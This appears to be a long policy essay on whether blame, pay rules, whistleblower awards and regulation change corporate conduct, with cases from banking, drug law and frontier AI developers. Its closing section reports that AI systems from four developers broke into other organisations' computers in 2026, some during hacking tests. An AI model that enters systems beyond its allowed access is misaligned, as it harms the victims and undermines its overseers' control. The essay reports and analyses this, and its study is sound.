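Kane makes a stronger argument for blaming bank managers. When a very large bank is about to fail, the government usually rescues its creditors, so taxpayers bear losses they never agreed to. This is third-party harm. Rescues also make the judgment-proof problem worse. Lenders charge an ordinary company more if it takes huge risks, but they have little reason to charge a reckless bank more if they expect a rescue. Kane calls the deliberate use of this protection "theft by safety net" and wants the law to treat it as a crime. He thinks bankers will always find ways around technical rules unless their profession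 also comes to despise profits made at taxpayers' expense.

Britain has made senior bankers personally liable for some failures at their banks. A 2013 law made it a crime for a senior banker to cause a bank to fail through reckless misconduct, with a sentence of up to seven years. Prosecutors can use it only after a bank has failed, which limits its value as a deterrent to mis-selling or money laundering. Since 2016, each senior manager at a British bank has also had a written list of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, regulators can fine or ban her for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament wanted senior managers to have to prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped the requirement before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

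Written responsibilities make it harder for managers to claim that a decision was somebody else's. The retail leaders at Wells Fargo might have found that excuse harder to use if the sales model had had a named owner. In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to discover who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about an employee. The case shows that regulators will use their powers against someone at the top, but it is little evidence of whether other managers behave better. A manager may also protect herself by collecting signed memos instead of fixing problems. In July 2025, the British government and regulators proposed simplifying the rules, aiming to halve the burden on firms.

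Regulators have also tried to change how banks pay the people who take risks. From 2014, the European Union limited these employees' bonuses to the amount of their salary, or twice that amount if shareholders agreed. Suppose a trader earns €1 million in salary and €3 million in bonus. To keep paying her €4 million, the bank has to raise her salary to €2 million under the stricter limit, or to about €1.33 million under the looser one.

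Banks responded to the European Union's cap on bonuses by increasing fixed pay and inventing allowances, many of which the European Banking Authority rejected in 2014 as disguised bonuses. Traders had less to gain from risky bets, but banks had to pay them more in bad years and had less pay to withhold if they misbehaved. British regulators cited both drawbacks when they abolished the cap in October 2023, but the European Union kept it.

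Deferring a bonus avoids some of these side effects because it delays the money instead of converting it into salary. Suppose a trader can make a bet that is equally likely to earn her a €2 million bonus or lead to a disaster that appears a year later. If the bank pays bonuses immediately and never asks for them back, she has a financial incentive to take the bet. But if she also has €3 million in deferred pay from earlier years that she would forfeit in a disaster, she is equally likely to gain €2 million or lose €3 million, so the bet costs her €500,000 on average.

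Deferral therefore works better on a banker who has accumulated a lot of unpaid bonuses than on a new recruit. A competitor can also undo it by hiring the banker and replacing the bonuses she forfeits. Clawback recovers money the bank has already paid, but by then the banker may have spent it or may fight the claim in court.

Wells Fargo's board cancelled or took back more than $60 million each from its former chief executive and the former head of its retail business, but only after the scandal had become public. The threat of losing pay had not stopped them from ignoring 14 years of warnings. British regulators used to make senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonus. In October 2025, they reduced this to four years, which leaves less time for a hidden loss to appear while the banker still has money at stake.

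### Finding out sooner

All of these penalties depend on someone discovering the misconduct. Since 2011, the SEC has paid people whose information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. They receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, much as informers who expose Medicare fraud can. The SEC made its largest award, of nearly $279 million, in 2023.

The award has to compensate for a serious risk. An employee who expects to lose $1 million in future earnings by reporting her bank, and thinks that one report in ten succeeds, needs an award of more than $10 million to come out ahead. If the award is 20 percent of the penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million. The scheme therefore works better against large frauds than small ones, unless the employee also has a moral reason to speak. It also makes a conspiracy harder to maintain, because each new member could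 be paid to reveal it.

Lund and Sarin report that tips to the SEC rose in nearly every year after the scheme began. They could not tell how much of the rise came from more misconduct, more awareness of the awards or weaker obstacles to reporting. Some companies had used employment contracts to discourage staff from going to the SEC, and one took away the severance pay of anyone who did. The SEC began to penalize these companies in 2015. The increase shows that people respond to the awards, but it is harder to establish whether the awards lead banks to break fewer rules.

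In February 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, proposed to name more of the firms it was investigating when it thought this was in the public interest. Until then it had named them only in exceptional circumstances. It argued that announcing an investigation would warn customers, encourage witnesses to come forward and show other firms what it was worried about, perhaps years before the case ended.

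Banks, their lobbyists and politicians objected that the regulator would punish firms before it had proved anything. Armour and colleagues estimated that when British financial firms harmed their customers or investors, the damage to their reputations cost them about 2.3 percent of their market value. For a firm worth £10 billion, that is £230 million. If investors believe that one investigation in three ends in a penalty, announcing an investigation should immediately cost the firm about £77 million, even if it is innocent. Its share price may recover when the regulator clears it, but customers who have left may not come back, and frightened depositors could bring down a bank in days.

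In November 2024, the regulator offered firms more notice and promised to consider the effect on them. Critics were still not satisfied, and the regulator dropped the plan in March 2025. It kept the exceptional circumstances test and went ahead with narrower changes, such as confirming investigations that have already become public.

The objection seems strong for banks that depend on depositors' confidence. The best evidence for naming firms, Johnson's research on workplace safety, comes from press releases about violations that inspectors had already found, so it doesn't justify publicizing a suspicion. But the regulator also gave up the chance to warn customers, who may keep buying a harmful product during a long investigation. Faster investigations would reduce that harm without condemning innocent firms.

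### Removing the chance to lie

*Building Better Compliance* describes an American rule about petrol pumps. It was illegal to put leaded petrol into a car designed for unleaded, but officials could not watch every driver, so they required leaded pumps to have a nozzle that did not fit the tanks of unleaded cars. Regulators later took a similar approach to one of the world's most important interest rates.

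Libor was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another, and lenders used it to set payments on mortgages, business loans and contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day, a group of banks estimated what they would have to pay. The organizers discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. Banks rarely lent to one another for longer periods, so the estimates were often not based on actual loans.

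The same banks held contracts whose value depended on Libor. Suppose 16 banks submit estimates and Libor is the average of the middle eight. One of those eight banks expects to pay 3.02 percent but submits 2.90 percent. Its estimate drops into the bottom four, and another bank's estimate of 2.98 percent replaces 3.02 percent in the average. Libor falls by 0.04 / 8 = 0.005 percentage points. If the bank owes three months of interest on contracts worth $100 billion, it saves $1.25 million. It could save more by persuading other banks to join in. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low estimates because a high one would have suggested that lenders did not trust them.

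In 2012, American and British authorities fined Barclays £290 million for manipulating Libor, and other banks later paid billions. Punishing individuals was difficult because a Libor submission was an opinion. Tom Hayes, a former trader at UBS and Citigroup, spent five and a half years in prison. The UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction in July 2025 because the judge had told the jury, as a matter of law, that an estimate influenced by a bank's trading interests could not be genuine, when the jury should have decided that for itself. The court thought a properly instructed jury could have convicted him on ample evidence, but the case shows how hard it is to prove that an estimate was dishonest.

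Regulators replaced Libor with rates based on transactions. Banks stopped submitting estimates for most currencies at the end of 2021 and for the dollar in June 2023. The main dollar replacement, SOFR, is the median rate, weighted by loan size, on more than $1 trillion of overnight loans backed by US government bonds. A bank that wanted to lower the rate would now have to lend money at below-market rates instead of just submitting a lower number.

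A bank that tried to lower SOFR, the rate that replaced Libor, by lending $50 billion every night for three months at 0.1 percentage points below the market rate would lose about $12.5 million, ten times what it saved by lying about Libor in the earlier example. Even that might not move the rate, because there would be a trillion dollars of other loans. SOFR therefore works equally well whether bankers are honest or not, which is what Hume asked of a rule. But it also measures something different from Libor. In a crisis, banks may have to pay much more to borrow while SOFR stays low, so a bank that has made loans at a rate linked to SOFR can lose money.

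Rates based on transactions can also be manipulated, especially if few trades count. Currency traders used a benchmark calculated from trades in a one-minute window each afternoon. In 2014, regulators fined several large banks because their traders had shared information about customers' orders in chat rooms and timed their own trades to push the benchmark up or down. The following year, the organizers widened the window to five minutes, which made the benchmark more expensive to move.

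## Does outrage help good rules get passed and enforced?

Regulators replaced Libor after a scandal, and Congress removed the cap on Medicaid rebates after years of anger about insulin prices. Condemnation may therefore matter more for its effect on lawmakers than for its direct effect on firms. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars often claim new regulatory laws follow tragedies or scandals. Two American drug laws help test this claim, because a bill already existed when each disaster became news.

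### The poisonous elixir

In the early 1930s, American companies could sell a new medicine without testing it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against adulterated or mislabelled products, but only once they were on sale. In June 1933, Senator Royal Copeland introduced a stronger bill that FDA officials had largely written. Congress took five years to pass it.

In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft the bill, wrote that the public hardly noticed it. He admitted that he was biased. He mostly blamed newspapers and magazines, which feared losing advertising. The *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page once in five years, for a story about a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

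The FDA could not legally spend public money on lobbying Congress, so it put bad products on display. *Part II* of the FDA's official history mentions a worthless diabetes cure called Banbar, a radium tonic that slowly killed people, and an eyelash dye that blinded a woman, all of which were legal. A reporter called the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors". Manufacturers gave it more publicity by attacking it, but the bill still did not pass.

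In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug for infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked only the flavour, appearance and smell before sending out 633 shipments. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The company's owner said he did not feel "any responsibility on our part". The FDA could seize the stock only because the company had called it an "elixir", which means a solution in alcohol, and it contained no alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the company would have broken no law.

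Cavers thought the deaths might well have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier bills. Those bills had the FDA act only after a product went on sale, and he believed Congress would never have accepted a general licensing system. After the deaths, Copeland proposed a narrower licensing rule that required the government to find a new drug "not unsafe" before a company could sell it. Outrage made this ambitious rule easy to pass, and the Senate approved it without debate. Congress put a similar clause into the final law.

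It is less clear that outrage passed the rest of the bill. According to the FDA's history, the outcry pushed the bill through Congress, but Cavers wrote that there was seldom much doubt that some law would pass. In his view, manufacturers concentrated on weakening the bill rather than killing it because they depended on their customers' goodwill, and a victory might have convinced the public that they had something to hide. Fear of condemnation was therefore already restraining them before the deaths.

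They kept doing so after the deaths. In March 1938, Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had wanted to keep that power. Unless a product could injure people or prosecutors could prove intent to defraud, an advertiser who lied risked only an order to stop. Some House members wanted fines of up to $3,000 for such lies. The sponsor of the FTC's bill opposed the fines, saying, "This is not the practical way to deal with business men."

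Apple growers wanted courts to be able to overrule the government's limits on lead and arsenic left on fruit. In June 1938, the House passed a version of the bill that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation for the whole country. Women's organizations and other consumer groups, which had followed the bill for years, protested, and negotiators from the two houses made the clause much less harmful. The public was angry about a poisonous medicine, but only organized groups were paying attention to the rules on judicial review.

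The elixir also drew attention to one kind of danger, that of poisonous drugs. Ineffective drugs could kill too. Banbar was a harmless weed extract, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die. The 1938 law banned false claims on labels and required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but not that they worked.

### Thalidomide and the price of pills

Congress added that requirement in 1962, at the end of an inquiry that began with prices. In 1958 the FTC published a report on how companies made and priced antibiotics. According to *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019), the report covered much the same ground as the hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959. Higby (2017) recalls in *Looking Back at Pharmacy and the Kefauver Hearings* that the hearings concerned price fixing. Kefauver wanted to let competitors copy patented drugs sooner and to stop misleading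 advertising. By the summer of 1962, his opponents in the Senate had removed the patent limits and weakened much of the rest of his bill.

Then newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused birth defects. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* attributes more than 10,000 cases worldwide to the drug. The United States had mostly escaped because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had used the 1938 law to refuse approval. But the company that hoped to sell thalidomide had already given it to about 1,200 American doctors in a loosely supervised trial, and some 20,000 patients took it. Kefauver's bill came back with new provisions that the FDA had drafted, and Congress passed it unanimously in October.

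Some of the new rules tightened control over drug trials, which was how thalidomide had reached Americans. The most important rule, which required companies to prove that their drugs were effective, addressed a different problem. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, but it harmed unborn children, and the 1938 law had already kept it off the American market.

The rule was still a good one. When experts later reviewed the drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, they judged about 40 percent of them ineffective. But the patent limits did not return, so the law did little about prices, which were Kefauver's original complaint. It may even have made competition harder, since small companies have more trouble paying for trials that show a drug works.

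In both cases, experts or legislators had spent years preparing a bill, and the disaster led Congress to pass a stronger one than it otherwise would have. The disaster also influenced which clauses survived, but these were not necessarily the ones that would prevent the most harm.

These cases also make outrage look more powerful than it is, because they are famous for leading to laws. Other drugs had harmed people in the 1930s without prompting Congress to act. In 1937 the head of the FDA complained that one of them, dinitrophenol, had caused deaths and blindness for years and was still doing so. Measuring a scandal's effect requires comparing people who hear about it with similar people who do not.

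### Reading about a bank scandal

In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee made this comparison in 2020 with surveys in six countries. They first questioned 27,673 people. A few weeks later, they randomly assigned those who returned to read different news articles based on real coverage. Some read about a scandal at a large bank in their own country, such as Wells Fargo in the United States. A control group read ordinary business news about a non-bank company. Everyone then responded to six statements about financial regulation, and the researchers combined the responses into a scale from 1 to 5.

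The scandal article had five versions. One gave just the facts, two added comments from a left-wing or right-wing party, one blamed cosy relations between banks and government, and one followed a victim. All five raised support for regulation, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. An increase of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving up a full point and the rest not changing their minds. A flattering article about the bank had no clear effect.

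The researchers repeated the test later that year with different banks and only the article about cosy relations. The average effect across the six countries was smaller, at 0.06 points, and the results for individual countries were inconsistent.

| | First test, all scandal articles | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Support rose | Support rose |
| France | Support rose | Support rose |
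| Germany | Support rose | No clear change |
| Switzerland | No clear change | No clear change |
| United Kingdom | No clear change | Support rose |
| United States | Support rose | No clear change |

Culpepper and colleagues suggest that Swiss readers were less responsive because they trust their banks more, and that the American election interfered with the second test. These explanations are plausible, but the differences between countries in the first test could easily be due to chance.

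This is good evidence that news of a scandal increases support for regulation, at least immediately afterward. A real scandal might have a larger effect, since it can stay in the news for weeks, or a smaller one, since many people will not read about it. The scale also mixes blame with incentive design. It included a statement that reckless bank executives should go to jail and another about bonuses that encourage risk, so someone who only wanted bankers jailed would count as a supporter of regulation.

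A later experiment used the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports that coverage of the scandal raised support for technology regulation in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Readers also came to see the issue as more important. This may matter more than the increase in support, because politicians have little reason to anger an industry over something voters favour but rarely think about.

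Anger seemed to explain part of the change in opinion, and a report on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes the same finding for bank scandals. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers randomly chose who read about a scandal but couldn't control who got angry, and the angriest readers may have differed in other ways. People who came to see the issue as more important were also more willing to act on it politically, but this too is only a correlation.

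According to a review in Prospect, Culpepper and Lee argue in their 2026 book, *Billionaire Backlash*, that scandals can make it too embarrassing for legislators to keep blocking a reform. Their best-known case is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. The financial crisis had not been enough to get it through the Senate. At a televised hearing in April 2010, senators questioned Goldman Sachs about profiting from investments that its own staff had disparaged. Culpepper and Lee contend in *The Art of the Shitty Deal* that the hearing made one bank and its chief executive the face of the industry. Republicans soon stopped blocking debate on the bill. The timing supports the argument, though Democrats were also pressuring them by calling repeated votes.

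Roberta Romano, a legal scholar whom Culpepper and colleagues cite, calls it an iron law that the United States passes financial regulation quickly after a scandal and with too little information. Legislators who have to act within weeks will take whatever proposal is available, and interest groups keep proposals ready for such moments. Her criticism has some force, but it is partly an argument for preparing better bills before a scandal. The FDA had done that by 1937, which helps explain why the elixir led to a law that still forms the basis of American drug regulation.

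After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the House Republican majority had opposed only weeks earlier. But Congress left out a requirement that companies change auditors regularly, and the subject was probably too dull for many voters to notice the omission.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

An industry may also benefit from the rules its critics demand. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a rule that also enriched bootleggers.

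The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance, applies the idea to proposed AI laws. It accepts that many safety campaigners are sincere but argues that large companies may support strict rules because smaller rivals will struggle more to follow them. For example, a licence costing every company $20 million a year would take 1 percent of revenue from a company with $2 billion in annual revenue and half from one with $40 million. The large company may gain more from losing competitors than it pays for the licence.

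A rule can still be good even if somebody profits from it. If the small company is just as likely to poison its customers, it should have to test its products too. The coalition is more worrying when what a rule costs each company has little to do with the harm that company might cause. A charge for harm can avoid this problem, because a company that causes a tenth as much harm pays a tenth as much.

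But somebody has to set the charge, and industry can lobby over that too. In the earlier example of a menu of rules, a risky firm could defeat the scheme by getting one penalty reduced. Companies are better placed to win such fights when voters aren't watching, a situation Culpepper calls quiet politics. The FTC and the apple growers in the 1930s both did well on points of procedure that few people outside Washington would have followed. Public anger can help a company pass off a self-serving rule as a moral one, but when the public isn't paying attention, the company may not need a moral argument.

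R Street's own solution is to let private bodies compete to write and enforce the rules. It expects a lax body to lose credibility and then customers. Pollution auditors in Gujarat are evidence against this, because they won clients by being lenient. A private body would face better incentives if the people at risk chose and paid it, but people who live near a factory rarely do either.

### Persuasion with a penalty behind it

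Someone still has to enforce a rule after the public loses interest. The best-known strategy is the enforcement pyramid, from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. As with nursing homes, the regulator first appeals to the firm's sense of responsibility and turns to severe penalties only if persuasion fails.

Part of the case for combining moral appeals with penalties is that penalties alone can be too weak when a regulator can prosecute only a few violators. Suppose 100 factories each gain $2 million by breaking a rule. The fine is $10 million, but the regulator has enough staff to prosecute only 15 factories a year. If all 100 break the rule and the regulator picks 15 at random, each factory expects to pay $1.5 million, so each does better by breaking the rule.

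Now suppose she first visits every factory to ask it to comply, and 60 do. Each of the other 40 then has a 37.5 percent chance of prosecution and an expected penalty of $3.75 million, so the calculating ones should comply too. Persuasion has made the penalty credible without a bigger budget, and she may not have to prosecute anyone.

This works only if enough firms respond to the appeal. If 20 factories comply voluntarily, the other 80 expect to pay less than $1.9 million each and carry on. In this example, she needs at least 26 to comply voluntarily. Some will comply because their managers feel guilty, and others because they had not understood the rule until then, like the incompetent firms that Kagan and Scholz described.

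The penalty also protects firms that comply willingly. A manager who spends money on filters because it is right will feel foolish if her competitor ignores the rule and undercuts her prices. She is more likely to keep her filters running if she trusts the regulator to penalize him.

A regulator needs several levels of penalty because firms won't believe an extreme threat over a minor offence. If her only power is to close a factory, its manager can safely assume she won't use it over a late report. A small fine she will certainly impose may worry him more.

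### When firms resent the blame

The pyramid assumes that firms will take a moral appeal seriously. *The "compliance" trap* (Parker, 2006) examined what happens when they do not, using the Australian competition regulator's cases against cartels, which are groups of competitors that secretly agree on prices. The regulator helped fund the research.

Parker starts from the deterrence trap, the problem that a fine large enough to deter a company may be more than it can pay. She argues that a skilful regulator can get around this by combining the available penalties with a moral judgment, so that managers comply partly because they accept that price-fixing is wrong.

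In Australia, though, there was too little political support for treating cartels as a serious moral matter, which led to what Parker calls the compliance trap. She found that without this support, business offenders were likely to see the regulator's blame as unfair or stigmatizing, which made them less likely to comply in the long run. Large companies were also likely to lobby for a weaker regulator. Most regulators would then avoid the conflict by enforcing the law softly, and therefore ineffectively.

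Britain's Financial Conduct Authority met similar resistance when it proposed naming more of the firms it was investigating, and it dropped the plan. But firms have an interest in calling any accusation unfair, so their complaints do not prove that a regulator has been too harsh. Whether legislators and the public side with the firm is better evidence.

William Laufer, an American scholar of corporate crime, complains that such crime arouses too little moral indignation. He and Parker can both be right about the same case, even though Parker worries about firms that feel unfairly blamed. If few people think price-fixing is shameful, a regulator who calls it shameful will seem to be imposing her own opinion, and the firm will find politicians willing to agree with it.

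Indignation also depends on how visible the harm is and whether its victims can be identified, as well as on the amount of harm. A cartel that overcharges a million households by $30 each takes $30 million, but most of its victims will never know, and few would protest over $30 if they did. Massengill's victims were identifiable, and one mother wrote to President Roosevelt describing how her daughter had died. Regulators of less visible offences cannot count on such public support, even if the total damage is large.

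A regulator can try to build support by publicizing the victims before condemning the firms, as the FDA did with its exhibit. Legislators can help by stating in the law how serious they consider the offence. Australia treated price-fixing as a civil matter when Parker was writing, but in 2009 Parliament made serious cartel conduct a crime, with prison sentences of up to ten years. A company that objected to the regulator's moral tone would now have to dispute Parliament's judgment as well.

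## Does condemnation move frontier AI developers?

The Australian competition regulator struggled to make price-fixing shameful when few politicians thought it was. Some campaigners face a similar task with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These campaigners believe that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are risking human extinction, and they want the public to regard this work as evil.

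### The case for stigma

The campaigners mainly want to cut off the developers' supply of staff and money. A developer can't build a new model without highly skilled researchers, and these researchers are used to admiration. Unlike scientists in long-controversial fields, they have had little practice at living with hostility. They also have well-paid alternatives, such as cybersecurity or computer games. If their friends and parents considered the job disgraceful, many might leave. Investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons might then also avoid AI.

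Supporters of stigma also think that a ban on dangerous AI would depend on it, because officials will be more willing to close a profitable laboratory if they think it is doing wrong. They point out that moral campaigns accompanied the bans on slavery, landmines and chemical weapons. But this list leaves out the campaigns that failed. Militant vegans have called meat-eaters murderers for years, and most people still eat meat. Supporters reply that condemning meat means condemning almost everybody, whereas very few people build AI models. This reply is fair, but it gets weaker as more people come to depend on AI at work.

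One version of the proposal would treat AI researchers as traitors to their species, ostracize them for some months, and then forgive those who expose what their employers are doing. It combines Braithwaite's two kinds of shaming, with stigma first and reintegration afterwards. His theory predicts trouble at the first stage. Ostracized researchers could easily find people who admire their work, and by the time they were offered forgiveness, they might have stopped listening to the people offering it.

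### The case against making enemies

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, an essay in an online discussion forum, argues that telling two groups they are enemies makes them more likely to act like enemies. It says that people in a conflict may still look for a deal that suits both sides, while enemies generally stop looking. Its example is a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent campaigner on AI risk, told the American Secretary of War that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. An official who believed this would have less reason to negotiate safety measures with those companies. One commenter feared that the Secretary might even restrict the companies' own safety measures in the name of national sovereignty.

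Other commenters defended plain speaking. One argued that if AI companies already see politicians as obstacles, a politician who treats them as partners is easy to exploit and benefits from a warning. Another thought that people who won't call a mortal threat an enemy will not convince anyone that they believe in the threat. A more practical objection to politeness was that many plans for governing AI assume the heads of rival developers can work together, so hiding how much some of them dislike each other will encourage bad plans.

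The essay describes how hostility could lead to disaster but gives no case in which hostile words made an AI developer less careful. The argument for stigma has the same weakness, since it relies on comparisons with other industries and guesses about how researchers would react.

### Blaming the people in charge

Some people who accept that developing frontier AI is wrong would blame companies and their leaders rather than ordinary staff, because leaders choose what to build and what to tell the public. Critics of those leaders can appeal to an existing norm, since most people already think it is wrong for an executive to play down a danger he believes in. No comparable norm forbids an engineer from taking a job at an AI company. Campaigns against tobacco, weapons and fossil fuels have mostly targeted companies, executives and politicians, so little is known about what effect a campaign against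 researchers would have.

A commenter on the essay about enmity suggests condemning what someone does without telling him what kind of person he is. If people call a researcher a murderer, he may start to think of himself as one, and colleagues who might have changed his mind may decide that he can't be persuaded. This approach is close to reintegrative shaming, which worked better than contempt in Australian nursing homes.

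Evidence from other industries favours this middle view. In Sooy's experiment, only a personal admission of fault changed managers' decisions. That is a reason to name the executive who approved a dangerous test, instead of denouncing "the AI industry" or everyone who works in it. But staff may be campaigners' best source of pressure, so campaigners could still ask researchers to quit or speak out, without calling them evil.

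### Strangers, staff and candid executives

Condemnation has generally worked best when the victims were a company's own customers or workers, but many of the people an AI developer might harm are neither. In July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. People who use ChatGPT to draft emails got the same service after the break-in as before. Armour and colleagues detected no reputational penalty for harm to third parties, and AI customers may be just as indifferent to it.

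A catastrophe would harm customers too, but a customer who switches from one frontier developer to another hardly changes her own chance of dying in it. She therefore has little selfish reason to join a boycott. She would have to do it for other people's sake, or because she believes enough customers will join her to change the company's behaviour.

Staff are in a much stronger position. The press releases that Johnson studied worked only where unions were fairly strong, but AI researchers can bargain without a union because they are scarce and competitors want to hire them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined the company because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always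 become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei gives no figures, and he has an interest in presenting his company as a good influence. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but points out that a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to seem like a good fit. Other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about safety. Even if Amodei is right, the example is better evidence for the effect of praising one employer than for the effect of condemning another.

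Staff also push for safety only if they want it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, cites reporting that some Anthropic employees had come to expect that humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Amodei disputed the report and rejected the idea. If some staff do think this way, they may see no shame in rapid progress.

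The industry is also unusual because its leaders describe the danger themselves. Journalists often create a scandal by revealing what a company has hidden, which is harder when the company has already published the accusation. According to an opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Anthropic's draft prospectus told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The article also says Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent.

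Newport, a computer scientist, calls such warnings "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks the developers' conduct is indefensible whether or not they believe their warnings. If they do, he argues, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

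Newport leaves out Amodei's actual position, that others will build powerful AI anyway and that a careful company can make the result safer. Ford's excuse sounds absurd because a rival's burning truck does not make Ford's trucks safer to sell. The excuse might be true for AI, so critics have to show why it is wrong.

Newport's requests to the companies are also a little odd. He asks them to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, explain the benefits and affirm that they do not intend to cause a catastrophe. A company could do all of this by changing its publicity without changing its models. One of his readers replied that fossil-fuel companies knew about grave risks and hid them. If critics condemn developers for their warnings, developers may go quiet about the danger, as staff at the Sydney nursing home did about falls, and outsiders would find it harder to regulate the industry.

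### The withdrawn promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional pledge to pause AI development if its safeguards were inadequate. The decision is a useful test of the replacement logic, the excuse that a competitor would do the harm anyway.

Suppose a developer thinks that training its next model carries a 1 percent chance of disaster. If it pauses, a less careful rival might take its place, with a 1.5 percent chance of disaster. If the rival is certain to do so, pausing raises the risk from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, and a conscientious developer would continue. But if there is only a 40 percent chance that the rival takes its place, pausing lowers the risk to 0.6 percent. The choice depends on how likely and how dangerous the replacement is, and the developer has a financial interest in estimating both as high. Its rivals can make the same calculation about it,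 so they may all continue even though each would prefer that everyone stopped.

In November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Yet his story about recruits weakens the excuse that competitors would replace a company that paused. That excuse treats competitors' behaviour as fixed, but he says they copy responsible practices when they fear losing staff. A company that pauses might therefore lose some business to its rivals but also make them somewhat more careful.

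Zvi accepts that Anthropic influences its competitors but thinks the influence is harmful as well as good. By building more capable models, Anthropic encourages others to do the same. He also considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also says that a company that isn't in the lead can still set an example, though a less powerful one. Zvi takes this as a reason for Anthropic to race less hard.

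Nine months after withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, without waiting for rivals to do the same. Fear of replacement had apparently ruled out an open-ended promise to stop, but not a short delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would give up nearly half of a three-month lead.

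At least one rival seems to have kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) claims that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The article looks like a repost from elsewhere, so the count may be unreliable. Even if the count is right, those models were presumably well into development before Anthropic announced its delay, so they do not show that Google took advantage of the delay.

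Public criticism did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its pledge, and no outsider had the power to do so. Wells Fargo, by contrast, could not itself lift the limit on its growth.

### Break-ins during safety tests

In the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers. Several of the break-ins happened during tests of the systems' hacking ability. The table follows the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

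| Disclosure | Developer | Victims | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three organizations | Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| 5 August | Meta | One company | Meta blamed a wrongly configured test |
| 18 September | Google | Three companies | The *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it |

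The Google case is the clearest evidence here that outside scrutiny changed what a developer did. In May, Google's model guessed a password in one incident and found passwords and credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed the incidents about four months later, after the newspaper's inquiry. A reporter's question isn't condemnation, but Google could expect condemnation if the newspaper published the story first.

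Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's embarrassment may well have prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and a company that confesses can expect better treatment than one exposed by somebody else. But Anthropic also had legal reasons to investigate, because its system had entered other people's computers without permission. The victims might have discovered the break-ins themselves, as Hugging Face did.

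These disclosures gave the public new information, but they did not commit any of the four companies to report the next break-in. They also made the companies harder to compare. Anthropic found three victims by examining a very large number of test runs, and a developer that examined fewer runs might have had fewer victims to report. If newspapers rank developers by the number of incidents they admit, they will punish those that search most thoroughly.

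### The pauses in September

Early in September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei's essay was probably in preparation before Coxon left, so his accusation probably did not prompt it. Developers also give up nothing by endorsing a slower pace until one of them slows down.

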